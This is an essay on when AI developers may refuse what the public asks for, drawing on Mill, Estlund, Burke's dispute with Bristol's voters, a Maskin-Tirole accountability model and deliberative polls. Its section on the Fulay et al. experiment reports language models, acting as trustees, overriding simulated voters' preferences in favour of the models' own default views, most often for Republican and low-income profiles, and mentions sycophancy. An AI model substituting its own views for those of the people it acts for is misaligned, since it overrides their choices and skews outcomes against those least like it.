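# When should AI developers refuse what the public explicitly asks for

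## Who the public is and what refusing means

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot, ChatGPT, two weeks later. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* reported 21,900 signatures on a petition to reinstate the model, but OpenAI still retired it.

AI developers are the companies that train models and decide who may use them, for what, and for how long. Most of these decisions are ordinary business, but sometimes a developer refuses something that many people plainly want, often because it thinks the thing is risky. Examples include a flattering model, erotica, open access to a model that can find software flaws, and military use without conditions. What gives an unelected company the standing to refuse, and when should it?

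When a CBS News interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman, he answered "No one. Honestly, no one", as Fortune (2025) reported. A few months later, he attributed the power of some AI companies partly to chance, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei is an interested party, but he is plainly right that nobody elected them. That doesn't settle whether developers may refuse public requests, since bakers and publishers are also unelected and turn people away.

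### Four ways of asking

People express their wishes to developers as users and customers, in polls and consultations, and through elected governments. Each route involves different people and gives developers different evidence of what they want.

Users and customers ask by paying, cancelling, complaining and signing petitions. They know the product, but they are a self-selected group. OpenAI put the share of its users who still chose GPT-4o each day at 0.1%, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, converted to about 100,000 people. Their petition is good evidence that some people cared a great deal, but hardly any evidence of what the other 99.9% thought. A smaller petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, argued that subscribers should choose the model, rather than OpenAI,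 because they pay. Payment does entitle customers to whatever the company promised, but not necessarily to a say in what it offers next year.

A pollster, by contrast, draws a sample meant to represent the whole population, including people who have never used a chatbot but may still bear some of the risk. But respondents answer in seconds, perhaps about something they have never thought about, and face no consequences for answering badly.

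In a consultation, a developer, or someone working for it, gathers a group of people and asks them to work out an answer. How much that answer counts varies widely. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possibilities into levels by how much power a "unilateral authority" (here, the company) has handed over. At the bottom, the company simply decides. One level up, the participants inform the company, which picks the question and interprets the answer as it likes. At the next level, the participants write a decision that takes effect by default, unless the company amends or vetoes it by a process fixed in advance. Above that, their decision is binding. At the level after that, certain events automatically start a binding process, and at the top the company no longer controls when or how such processes run. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which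 a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model, sits near the bottom because the group's work informed the company but did not bind it. What refusing means depends on the level, since a company can ignore advice it asked for without breaking any commitment but breaks its word if it rejects a decision it promised to follow.

An elected government can ask a developer for something in two ways. A legislature can pass a law, which is an instruction and not a request. A ministry can also ask as a customer, and its electoral mandate does not give those requests the force of law. Officials also may not pass on what voters want. Edmund Burke and the voters of Bristol already disagreed about whether a representative should act as a delegate, who does what the voters say, or as a trustee, who does what he or she judges to be good for them.

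The same people can ask for opposite things by different routes. A pharmacist might ask a chatbot about lethal doses for good professional reasons, get a refusal, and write to the company to ask for fewer refusals. That evening she might tell a pollster that AI companies should be much stricter about what their models tell people about drugs. She would be sincere both times, because she was thinking first of her own use, which she knows is harmless, and then of everyone else's. A developer that grants one of her requests refuses the other, so nobody could follow the instruction to "give the public what it asks for" as it stands.

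### What a developer claims when it refuses

A developer that refuses may be claiming a freedom not to supply something, a duty not to supply it, or the authority to decide whether anyone may have it. These claims need very different amounts of justification.

A developer needs almost no justification for choosing not to supply a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains that under US law a seller may generally choose whom to deal with, as long as the refusal is not part of an anticompetitive agreement or a predatory or exclusionary strategy to gain or keep a monopoly. OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring GPT-4o were ordinary business reasons of this kind. It said that few people used the model and that newer models had taken over what people liked about it, but did not call it dangerous.

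A duty not to supply is a stronger claim. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Once a company gives such a reason, outsiders can hold it to that reason. They can ask for the evidence, ask why an older model with the same fault is still on sale, and watch whether the company lowers its standard when a competitor launches something. A shopkeeper who simply chooses not to stock an item doesn't face this scrutiny.

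In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund defines authority as the moral power of one agent to require or forbid actions by others through commands. Philosophers usually distinguish it from mere power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does in *Authority*. A company that declines to sell a product does not command anyone, and developers seldom claim this authority outright. But if nobody else sells the product, their refusal can have the same effect as forbidding it.

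In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a proposed ban on selling alcohol, though it applied to traders, infringed the liberty of drinkers, because a state that deliberately makes wine unobtainable might as well forbid people to drink it. He was generally content to leave sellers free because buyers were equally free to go elsewhere. When buyers don't have that freedom, a seller's private decision to refuse them amounts to a prohibition.

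Not every sole supplier has this kind of hold over people, though. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's test, under which a person's terms are coercive only if their services are "crucial to my existence or the preservation of what I most value". By this test, a famous painter who refuses to paint a portrait coerces nobody, but the owner of the only spring in an oasis does if people settled there expecting water at a reasonable price and the other sources then dried up. An article from the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, calls this an error because the owner has merely refused an exchange. If Hayek is right, most AI products are closer to the portrait than to the water. But a hospital is somewhat like the settlers if it needs a flaw-finding model to protect its network and only one company has a good one. Hayek's phrase "what I most value" also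 covers a wide range of services. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some GPT-4o users were losing a support system they had relied on.

Mill held that someone who encourages another person to plan around his continuing to act in a certain way takes on new obligations. Other considerations may override those obligations, but he cannot ignore them. So a developer needs more justification to withdraw a product people have come to depend on than to never offer it.

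Competition law gives little help to a user whose request is refused. The FTC notes that a firm with market power may face limits on its refusals, but the concern is with refusals that protect or extend a monopoly. US courts have also recognised "essential facilities", which are things a competitor needs and can neither get elsewhere nor reasonably duplicate. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law*, describes the resulting duty as one to deal with competitors, which does not cover someone who only wants to use the model. It adds that a 2004 Supreme Court ruling put even this duty in doubt.

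If another company will soon sell the same thing, customers can go there instead, so a refusal prevents very little and decides only what the refusing company itself does. The substitute can even come from the same company. OpenAI left GPT-4o available through its API, which lets outside programmers use its models, and some users began rebuilding their lost companion that way. A developer may still have a duty to refuse, since someone who thinks a sale is wrong isn't obliged to make it just because the shop next door will. But a developer that defends its refusal by the harm it prevents may count only harm that wouldn't happen anyway. That might be the harm avoided during a few months' delay, or the harm avoided because some people don't bother to look elsewhere.

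The more a developer's refusal achieves, the harder it is to defend as a private choice. If refusing would keep something dangerous out of the world, the company is deciding for everybody.

### Wants, interests and harm to others

A want is what a person asks for, while an interest is what would make that person's life go better, which the person may misjudge. For example, someone may want a chatbot that praises their business plan but have an interest in hearing that the plan will fail.

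Mill gives the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means being able to do what one wants, and the man doesn't want to fall into the water. The passer-by overrides a want that rests on a mistake to serve another of the man's own wants. But if the bridge is only risky, nobody but the man can judge whether crossing is worth it, so others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Developers who refuse people for their own good are usually in this second situation, where harm is possible but not certain. The exception for absorption may matter a good deal for products that people talk to for hours a day, but it is also the easiest one to abuse, since almost any strong attachment can look like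 absorption to someone who doesn't share it.

The example rests on Mill's harm principle, under which people may rightfully force an adult to act or refrain from acting only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." The principle covers both legal penalties and the moral pressure of public opinion. Anyone may still persuade or advise the person, or keep their distance.

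Mill's principle has more conditions than its usual one-line version suggests. He admitted that everyone's conduct affects other people, and that a man who ruins himself will grieve his family. He thought society should step in only when there was "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public, and not merely a vague bad influence on society. Conduct that affects others with their free and undeceived consent stays within the sphere of liberty. Even harm to others does not always justify interference. Whoever wins a competitive examination disappoints the losers, for example, and society rightly allows that.

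Mill gives no grounds for forcing a developer to produce something it finds distasteful, because declining to sell is a way of keeping one's distance. But if a sole supplier withholds a product for its customers' own good, they can't get it elsewhere, and the supplier does to them what Mill would not allow a government to do. If it withholds the product because of third-party harm, meaning harm to people other than the one who asked, it at least has the right kind of reason.

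A developer that refuses a request to prevent misuse still has to consider its innocent customers. Mill discussed the same problem with the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, a ban would be right, but they also buy it for harmless and useful purposes, which a ban would prevent too. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would put poison out of reach for some honest buyers. Mill preferred that the seller record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that misuse could be traced. A model that can find flaws in software poses much the same problem, because people who repair flaws and people who exploit them ask for the same thing. Restricted release, to users the developer has chosen, is an option between flat refusal and general release to anyone who signs up or pays. It goes further than Mill's register, which recorded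 buyers without selecting them.

Decisions to grant the public's requests need examining too. Mill thought that liquor dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness was "a real evil" and justified restrictions on them that would otherwise infringe liberty. A developer that gives people what they ask for may be respecting their choices or selling them more of something that is bad for them, and the two look alike from outside.

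### Legitimacy and standing

Even if a developer has judged the harm correctly, someone can still ask why the judgement was the developer's to make. This is a question about legitimacy, the quality that makes a decision-maker's power acceptable to those subject to it. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates this normative sense from a descriptive one, which it traces to the sociologist Max Weber, where power is legitimate if people believe that it is. The normative sense is the relevant one here, so being popular does not give a developer legitimacy.

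Estlund uses the example of a jury. Suppose a properly run trial convicts an innocent man. Within limits, the jailer still has a duty not to let him out. If the jury instead acquits a guilty man, a neighbour who knows he is guilty still has no right to lock him in a cellar. On Estlund's account, the verdict has authority because of the procedure that produced it, and that procedure has to be reasonably good at finding the truth, since a coin toss would be just as fair but wouldn't bind anyone.

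In an AI version of this example, a legislature debates openly, hears the objections, and orders developers to give everyone access to a model that then causes a wave of break-ins. That decision is legitimate but bad. In another case, the only company with such a model withholds it from everyone on the private judgement of a few executives, and turns out to be right about the danger. Unlike the neighbour, the company has not locked anyone up, but its position is still closer to the neighbour's than to the jury's.

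Developers can reply that they built the model, tested it and know more about it than anyone else. Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it still comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund allowed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that there can be legitimate bosses, but not because they know best. The economist Bryan Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that knowing best is a far better ground for authority than "because there are more of us".

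The philosopher Joseph Raz's view is more favourable to developers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. A developer that knows of a hidden danger might meet this standard. But the public has to be able to tell that it does, and the developer holds most of the evidence and makes money from the result. This makes it hard to meet Estlund's requirement that a claim to expertise be acceptable to every point of view that is not crazy or vicious. Outside testers who publish what they find would help.

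Standing to refuse is more modest than authority. It is a justified claim to turn down a request from the public, which others have reason to accept even when they disagree with the decision. A bookshop has this standing without needing legitimacy, because it has no real power over its customers. A developer with several close rivals is much like the bookshop, but if it says it is refusing for safety reasons, it owes people reasons they can check. A developer that is the only source of something people badly need owes them more than reasons. They would want to know who made the decision, whether anyone heard their objections, and who could overturn it.

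## Edmund Burke and the voters of Bristol

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born politician and writer, represented Bristol in the House of Commons from 1774 to 1780 and refused several things its voters wanted. The dispute is the standard example of the difference between a delegate, who follows the voters' wishes, and a trustee, who follows his or her own judgement of their interests. Bristol's voters knew who had made the decisions, could tell him their objections, and could vote him out at the next election. An AI developer's customers have much less information and influence than this.

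### Burke's argument and the delegate's reply

Bristol was Britain's second port and lived largely on trade with America and the West Indies. In *Bristol and Burke*, the historian P. T. Underdown puts its electorate at about 5,000, the third largest in the kingdom. Many members of Parliament then owed their seats to only a handful of voters. Burke himself had sat for Wendover, where the voters were Lord Verney's tenants and voted as he wished. In Bristol, after 23 days of public voting, he won the second of the city's two seats with 2,707 votes. Henry Cruger, a merchant from New York, took the first with 3,565.

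Cruger told the crowd that electors had a right to instruct their members and that he would feel bound to obey. His supporters, the local radicals, had tried without success to instruct Bristol's previous members to vote for parliamentary reform. Burke spoke next, and his reply, the *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, is still the best-known defence of the trustee.

Burke conceded that a representative should give his constituents' wishes great weight, work tirelessly on their business, and always put their interest before his own. But he argued that a representative who set aside what he thought right just because his constituents disagreed would be betraying them. A delegate can reply that following instructions doesn't require him to stop thinking. He can argue with his voters as long as he likes, and if they insist on something his conscience forbids, he can resign and let them send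 someone else.

Burke then said that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail over his. But he thought it was a matter of reason, and that it was unreasonable for people to decide before the discussion starts, perhaps three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. Defenders of the delegate view answer that politics is partly a matter of will. Whether Bristol's merchants should lose income so that Irish merchants can earn more depends on whose losses count, and a debate in Westminster doesn't make that a technical question. Distant voters could also wait to read the arguments before sending their instructions.

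Finally, Burke said that Parliament was an assembly of one nation with one interest, rather than a meeting of ambassadors from rival interests, so a member for Bristol had to oppose Bristol if it wanted something plainly bad for everyone else. A defender of the delegate view will ask who decides what the nation's interest is. Landowners controlled so many seats that a member who set aside the wishes of a large trading city left that decision mostly to them.

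Burke's argument about deliberation is more convincing than his argument about a single national interest. People who have heard both sides often decide better than people who haven't. But this supports a representative who debates opponents in public and might change his mind. It gives much less support to executives who settle a question among themselves.

Cruger promised to obey his constituents, but he wasn't a reliable delegate. His supporters' programme included keeping people with government pensions out of Parliament, yet Underdown records that during the American war Cruger supplied the War Office with information about America and received £500 a year from the British government.

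### Three quarrels

The worst quarrel was about Ireland. British law kept Irish merchants out of most colonial trade, and in 1778 Burke supported proposals to relax it. Bristol's merchants believed that Irish competition would ruin them. Their guild, the Society of Merchant Venturers, held meetings, petitioned Parliament and wrote to every city and borough in the kingdom. Some of Burke's closest friends in the city were among the critics and warned him privately. He declined to come and face the merchants and instead wrote them long letters, including those of 23 April and 2 May 1778, which appear in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke*.

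The outcry delayed any real change until 1780, when the threat of an Irish revolt forced Parliament to give way. Burke defended himself that September before a large meeting of constituents, in *A Speech of Edmund Burke, Esq. at the Guildhall, in Bristol*. He argued that Britain could have made the concessions freely and earned some gratitude, but instead waited until the Irish had raised forty thousand armed men without the Crown's permission, and then surrendered everything at once. He said he had "maintained your interest, against your opinions", and had to look to "such opinions as you and I must have five years hence."

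That last remark lets us test trustees by whether people come to agree with a refusal once they have seen how things turn out. This is a stricter standard than a claim to know best, because a trustee can fail it. But the result comes too late to help anyone decide at the time, and a trustee can abuse the test by always saying that the five years aren't up yet.

The second quarrel was about debt. Existing law let creditors keep debtors in prison indefinitely, and Lord Beauchamp's bill would have let judges decide instead. Many in Bristol thought this would encourage fraud and petitioned against it. Burke supported the bill, but he presented their petition, asked a law officer to write an explanation of the bill for them, and persuaded Beauchamp to wait a week so they could object. The Speaker then fell ill, which extended the delay to a fortnight. After that, riots displaced the bill from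 the agenda, and it never passed.

Burke told the meeting that he could have claimed credit for the delay with the bill's opponents. Instead he said how sorry he was if even one man had spent another year in prison because of him. He had heard the opponents out before overruling them, as people usually ask, but the delay harmed debtors, who had not asked for it.

The third quarrel was about Catholics. A law of 1699 imposed life imprisonment for saying mass or keeping a Catholic school, and let a Catholic's nearest Protestant relative take his estate. In 1778 Parliament removed these penalties, without opposition, for Catholics who swore loyalty to the Crown. Burke supported the change but did not speak on it. In 1780 the Protestant Association petitioned to restore the penalties, rioters burned Catholic chapels and houses in London, and Burke worked night and day to defeat the petition.

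It is less clear that Burke was defying his voters here. Underdown lists religious toleration among the subjects on which he clashed with them. But Burke told the meeting that he had heard of strong feeling in Bristol and could find only four or five people who had signed up with the Association, though a candidate about to ask for votes had reason to play the matter down. He did meet respectable people who wished Parliament had consulted public opinion before changing the law. He replied that he had never been less sorry for anything he had done.

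His defence on this point was quite different from his defence on Ireland. He argued that toleration was good for Bristol, but also that voters had no power to authorise a representative to wrong or oppress anyone. He was happy to humour the people in harmless things, but said, "I never will act the tyrant for their amusement."

To justify his position on Ireland, Burke had to know Bristol's interests better than its voters did. His position on the Catholics needed only the principle that people can't hand over a right they never had. A developer that refuses a request because of third-party harm can use this second argument without claiming any special insight into its customers' lives, but it still has to be right about the harm. Burke could point to a priest whom a court had sentenced to life imprisonment for practising his religion, while a developer is often predicting what somebody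 might do with a model.

The meeting approved of his conduct and asked him to stand again. He started to canvass, saw that he could not win, and withdrew from the poll three days after the speech. His patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat at Malton, which he held until he retired in 1794.

Bristol's voters couldn't make Burke obey, but they could stop him from acting in their name. He could risk losing their support because Rockingham, his patron, could give him another seat. Underdown says that Burke was largely a free agent in his patrons' boroughs, but only because he and they mostly agreed. Someone who can ignore the voters often depends on somebody else. An AI developer may depend on its investors, whose wishes the public had no part in forming.

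### Pitkin's test

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin tried to keep what was right in both views. Representatives have to use their own judgement, or they would be mere tools. But the people they represent have judgement too, and representing them is not like looking after a baby. The two sides can therefore always come into conflict, though normally they shouldn't. When they do, the representative owes an explanation of why what people want isn't in their interest.

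Burke did fairly well by this test for most of his six years. He got a duty on imported maize changed at the request of Bristol merchants, won amendments for them in a bill on American trade, and by his own account ran errands for individual constituents at the Customs House and the Admiralty. When he disagreed with them on Irish trade, he explained himself in writing, and he explained himself again in 1780. But he visited the city in only two of those years. By the late 1770s the merchants were often asking other towns' members for help as well, which suggests that conflict had become fairly normal.

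Pitkin's test rules out some explanations from developers that would be acceptable from a shop. A shop can stop stocking a product because hardly anyone buys it, but that reason doesn't address the interests of the people who still want it. A developer that claims to be protecting its users has to say what it is protecting them from and why they would be worse off with what they asked for. If it makes this claim every week, it should suspect that it has misunderstood either their interests or its own job.

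### Whether a developer can be a trustee

In law, a trustee looks after property for someone else. Somebody appoints the trustee, who generally may not profit from the position beyond any agreed fee, and a court can remove a trustee who misbehaves. Burke's political version was roughly similar. Voters elected him, he had a duty to put his constituents' interests before his own, and he had to answer to voters at the next election.

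Developers face nothing like either election. Customers who can switch to a competitor may hurt a company more than losing an election hurts a politician with a patron, but that doesn't help people who bear the risks of a product they never bought.

The political theorist Michael Saward is more open to unelected representatives. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), he treats representation as something people claim, and not simply as a status that an election confers. Someone makes such a claim by telling an audience that a person or group stands for certain people. A rock star who says he speaks for poor Africans is making one, although they never voted for him. Saward doesn't dismiss the claim for that reason, but judges it by whether those people accept it when they are free to reject it.

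A developer that withholds a model "for the public's sake" is claiming to speak for the public, and so is a campaigner who demands the model's release in the public's name. Testing the developer's claim would require asking the people it says it is protecting, and letting them say no in a way that mattered. Subscriptions are poor evidence that people accept the claim, because people mostly subscribe to get the product. Silence is even worse, because most people don't know that anyone is speaking for them.

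A developer can therefore judge other people's interests and act on that judgement, as a trustee does, but it has appointed itself. Not all of its refusals are wrong, since some may need no trusteeship because the developer is only declining to sell something or is avoiding harm to others. But when it overrules people for their own good and they have no alternative, it claims the freedom Burke claimed, even though they can't vote it out as Bristol's voters could vote out Burke.

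### When opinion, insulation or accountability works best

Burke and Cruger argued about what representatives owe their voters. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole asked instead which arrangement is more likely to produce the right decision.

They imagine two decisions in a row, each a choice between two actions. The popular action is right for the public with probability p, which is at least one half. An official knows which action is right, but the public doesn't. The official is congruent, meaning that her goals match those of the people affected, with probability π, which is also at least one half. Otherwise, she always prefers the wrong action. A right decision is worth 1 to the public and a wrong one 0.

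If the public decides directly, it picks the popular action both times and can expect 2p right decisions. An insulated official, whom nobody can remove, does what she prefers both times. Her choices are right whenever she is congruent, so the public can expect 2π right decisions. Between these two options, the public should decide directly when p is larger than π and leave the matter to the official when π is larger.

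An accountable official faces an election between the two decisions. What she does depends on how much she wants to stay in office, which Maskin and Tirole write as δ. This ratio is the value to her of keeping the job divided by the value of getting her way on the first decision.

If δ is more than 1, the job matters more to her, so she panders, choosing the popular action even when she knows it serves people worse. Her first decision is then right with probability p. After winning the election, she no longer needs votes and does as she likes, so her second decision is right with probability π. The total is p + π, which is halfway between the other two results and so can never exceed the better of them.

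If δ is less than 1, she follows her own preference from the start, and the first decision is right with probability π. Voters then learn something about her. The popular action is right more often than not, so an official who chose it is more likely to be congruent, and they keep her if she did and replace her if she didn't. There are three ways for the second decision to come out right:

- She was congruent, the popular action was right and they kept her, which has probability πp.
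- She was congruent, the unpopular action was right, and they wrongly replaced her with someone who turned out to be congruent, which has probability π(1 − p)π.
- She was not congruent, the popular action was right, and they replaced her with someone congruent, which has probability (1 − π)pπ.

Adding these to the first decision gives π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)], which equals 2π + π(1 − π)(2p − 1). The first term is what the public would get from the insulated official, and the second is what it gains because elections sometimes remove bad officials. The second term is zero when p is one half, because voters then learn nothing about the official from her choice.

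Suppose popular opinion is right 60% of the time, and compare a fairly trustworthy official with one who has only a 50% chance of having the right goals, the lowest probability (π) that Maskin and Tirole allow.

| Who decides | Right decisions expected out of two | p = 0.6, π = 0.8 | p = 0.6, π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, directly | 2p | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| An insulated official | 2π | 1.60 | 1.00 |
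| An accountable official who panders (δ > 1) | p + π | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| An accountable official who doesn't pander (δ < 1) | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] | 1.63 | 1.05 |

Following public opinion is the worst choice for the trustworthy official, and whether she faces an election makes little difference as long as she doesn't pander. For the other official, following opinion is the best choice and insulating her from elections is the worst. The public is equally well informed in both columns, so the difference comes from how far it can trust the official's goals. A developer therefore can't justify overruling people just by showing that they are often mistaken.

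A developer doesn't fit neatly into any one row. Its customers can punish it by leaving, but other people have little power over it. If it cares more about keeping customers than about being right, it will pander to them, and everyone else will have to live with the result.

Pandering is one reason making officials answer to the public can backfire. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) describes a wider set of cases in which rational but poorly informed citizens reward bad actions, so that accountability makes an official less likely to serve the public.

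Maskin and Tirole also show that accountability works well when voters have a good chance of learning, before the election, whether the first decision was right. An official who badly wants to stay in office may then choose the right action whatever her own goals are. In that case the public can expect 1 + π right decisions, or 1.8 and 1.5 in the two examples, which is more than in any row of the table. This is a good argument for independent evaluators who publish what they find. Maskin and Tirole suggest that such evaluators should not have to please the public, since they might then pander too.

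Officials insulated from voters do relatively well when feedback is slow, the public knows little and good information is hard to get. Many decisions about AI models probably fit this description. But Maskin and Tirole also conclude that officials who answer to nobody should have less discretion than those who face elections. Their decisions may be just as good, but voters can't use them to weed out bad officials. For a developer, that would mean the power to refuse a short list of things it had named in advance, not a general licence to improve people.

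They extend the model to cases like that of the Catholics, where a majority wants something that may badly hurt a minority. Suppose the majority's proposal brings society a net gain of 1 with probability 0.8 and a net loss of 10 with probability 0.2. A direct vote always approves it, for an expected result of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. An insulated official who weighed both groups fairly would approve it only when it was harmless, for an expected result of 0.8. Real officials may favour one side, but the risk to the minority can be large enough to justify insulation anyway. This supports Burke's stand on toleration better than his stand on Irish trade, where the people he overruled were also those he said he was helping.

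### Why a costly refusal is better evidence

Everything in the table depends on π, which people can't observe directly and have to infer from what the developer does. In Maskin and Tirole's model, when officials don't pander, voters who see an unpopular decision become less confident that the official is congruent. With p at 0.6, their estimate falls from 80% to about 73%, or from 50% to 40%. On this reasoning, a developer that refuses a popular request should expect people to trust it less.

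Their model leaves out what a developer loses by refusing, and adding it can reverse the result. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of being congruent. A congruent developer refuses a popular request only when granting it would be wrong, whether or not refusing is profitable. If p is 0.6, that happens 40% of the time. A developer that isn't congruent cares only about money. A refusal multiplies the odds that the developer is congruent by the chance that a congruent developer would refuse, divided by the chance that a noncongruent one would.

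If refusing loses money, a developer that cares only about money will rarely do it. Suppose it refuses 10% of the time, for reasons outsiders can't see. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the developer is congruent by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and the probability rises from 50% to 80%. If refusing makes money, the developer that cares only about money will always refuse. A refusal then multiplies the odds by 0.4/1, and the probability falls to about 29%. The request and the refusal are the same in both cases, but in the second the developer had a reason to refuse that had nothing to do with the public.

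The 10% figure is only an illustration, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on it. A refusal is good evidence of congruence only if a developer with bad goals would have been less likely to make it.

A loss is evidence of sincerity only if it is real, though. A company may give up some sales now for a reputation that brings in more later, or gain by withholding a model because the refusal advertises how powerful the model is. Burke's loss is also open to doubt. He lost a prestigious seat because of his refusals, which is some evidence that he was sincere, but if he could count on Rockingham to find him another, he gave up less than it seems.

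A real loss is still evidence only about a developer's motives, because a developer can give up a lot of money over a mistaken belief about what is dangerous. Unlike the official in the model, no developer always knows which action is right.

### What happened when language models acted as trustees

An experiment with language models shows another way a well-meaning trustee can go wrong. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. They then had four models, all since superseded (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku), vote on policy proposals on the voters' behalf.

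Each model voted in two ways. As a delegate, it predicted how the person in the biography would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person, either in the short and long term or over six five-year periods. The researchers then combined each option's scores, varying the weight given to the future, and counted the option with the higher total as the model's vote.

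For example, one imaginary voter was Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supported her daughter and grandchildren. Acting as her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believed in self-reliance. Acting as her trustee, it scored her long-term outcome at 90 with the pension and 40 without it, so it voted for the pension. A real Margaret might well be better off with the pension, but she might also object that living by her principles is one of her interests and that the scores left it out.

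On five subjects where the researchers judged that experts broadly agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, the trustee votes mostly moved towards the expert view. Support for restricting emissions rose from an average of 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini's votes moved slightly away from the expert view on average, which the researchers attributed to unstable answers about tariffs and genetically modified food.

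There was no expert consensus on contested subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage. On these, each model's trustee votes moved towards its default answers, the ones it gave when asked what it would support with no voter in mind. When the trustee gave most weight to the long term, GPT-4o's agreement with its own defaults rose from 63% to 83%, and Claude Sonnet's from 57% to 72%.

The shift was very uneven, and the trustee method most often overruled people who had disagreed with the models' defaults to begin with. Across the four models, on average, votes cast for Republican profiles on contested subjects matched the defaults 19% of the time under the delegate method and nearly 62% under the trustee method. For Democratic profiles, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Votes cast for profiles with incomes under $50,000 also shifted much more than votes for those with incomes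 over $100,000.

Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off, in which trustees follow expert opinion better where it exists and are more biased where it doesn't. They link it to what they see as a delegate's failing, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. But on the subjects with an expert consensus, the models' default answers already matched the experts' views. The experiment therefore can't show whether the trustees were moving towards the experts or towards their own defaults, and a move towards their defaults would explain both sets of results.

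The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegates had predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees' choices would have been good for them. The experiment tested models rather than the companies that make them, but people who run companies could easily make the same mistake. Most of us would start from what we already believe is best if we were asked what would be best for a stranger in thirty years. A developer that refuses people for their own good should therefore check whether it mostly overrules the customers who are least like its own staff.

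## What people ask for after they deliberate

Burke's best argument against obeying his Bristol constituents was that they had decided before they heard the debate. A developer can make a similar argument about people who answer a poll in a few seconds, but not about people who have spent a weekend reading both sides and questioning experts. Political scientists have organised such weekends since the 1990s, and AI companies have recently begun to take part.

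### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll, a survey of a random sample of people before and after they read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003), in *Listening to Customers*, describe the steps:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey it before telling anyone much about the subject.
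2. They invite people from that sample to a meeting of a day or two.
3. They give the participants briefing material that sets out the options and the arguments about each. An advisory committee with members from opposing sides checks it for balance.
4. The participants alternate between small groups with a moderator and larger sessions in which they question panels of experts.
5. They answer the original questions again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers.

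Participants don't have to agree on anything. Each fills in the questionnaire alone, which makes it easier to resist pressure from the rest of the group. Organisers often also survey a control group of similar people who don't attend, to check that the meeting, not something in the news, changed people's minds.

Fishkin's case for the method starts with the flaws of ordinary polls. One person's answer almost never affects what happens, so few people have a reason to read about a subject like power stations before a pollster calls. Some have no opinion and make one up. When George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", about a third gave an opinion.

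A deliberative poll is meant to show what the whole public would think if everyone had a good chance to consider the question. Fishkin argues that this gives its result a "recommending force" that an ordinary poll lacks. Everyone has an equal chance of being selected, and the participants have heard opposing arguments. An ordinary poll also selects people at random but doesn't present them with opposing arguments, and a petition does neither.

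Deliberation also lets trustees check their judgment. Burke asked voters in Bristol to wait five years to see that he was right. A developer that believes people would accept its refusal if they knew what it knows can test this in a weekend by telling a few hundred of them. The test would show only whether its arguments persuade people, not whether its predictions are true.

### The Texas electricity polls

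In the 1990s, Texas required electricity companies to consult the public before asking the state's Public Utility Commission for permission to build or buy new sources of power. According to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998), the commission wanted the companies to consult scientific samples of people who had first had a chance to become informed. Between 1996 and 1998, eight companies held deliberative polls with their customers to meet this requirement.

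Each company brought together about 175 to 250 customers to compare renewable energy, fossil fuel plants, buying power from elsewhere, and reducing the need for power through efficiency. Advocates for each option sat on the advisory committees, and many spoke on the panels. Members of the commission also answered questions at most of the meetings.

The results are usually summarized as a rise from about 52% to 84% in the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable power. Lehr and colleagues report that the median customer would have added between $1 and $5 to the monthly bill before the meetings, depending on the company, and between $1.50 and $6.50 afterwards. A median of $1 or more means that at least half the customers would already have paid something, which fits the 52% figure, and Lehr and colleagues say that a much higher percentage would pay something afterwards. Customers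 who had offered nothing tended to offer a little, while those who had offered a lot tended to offer less. Lehr and colleagues also warn that people tell pollsters they will pay more than they really do.

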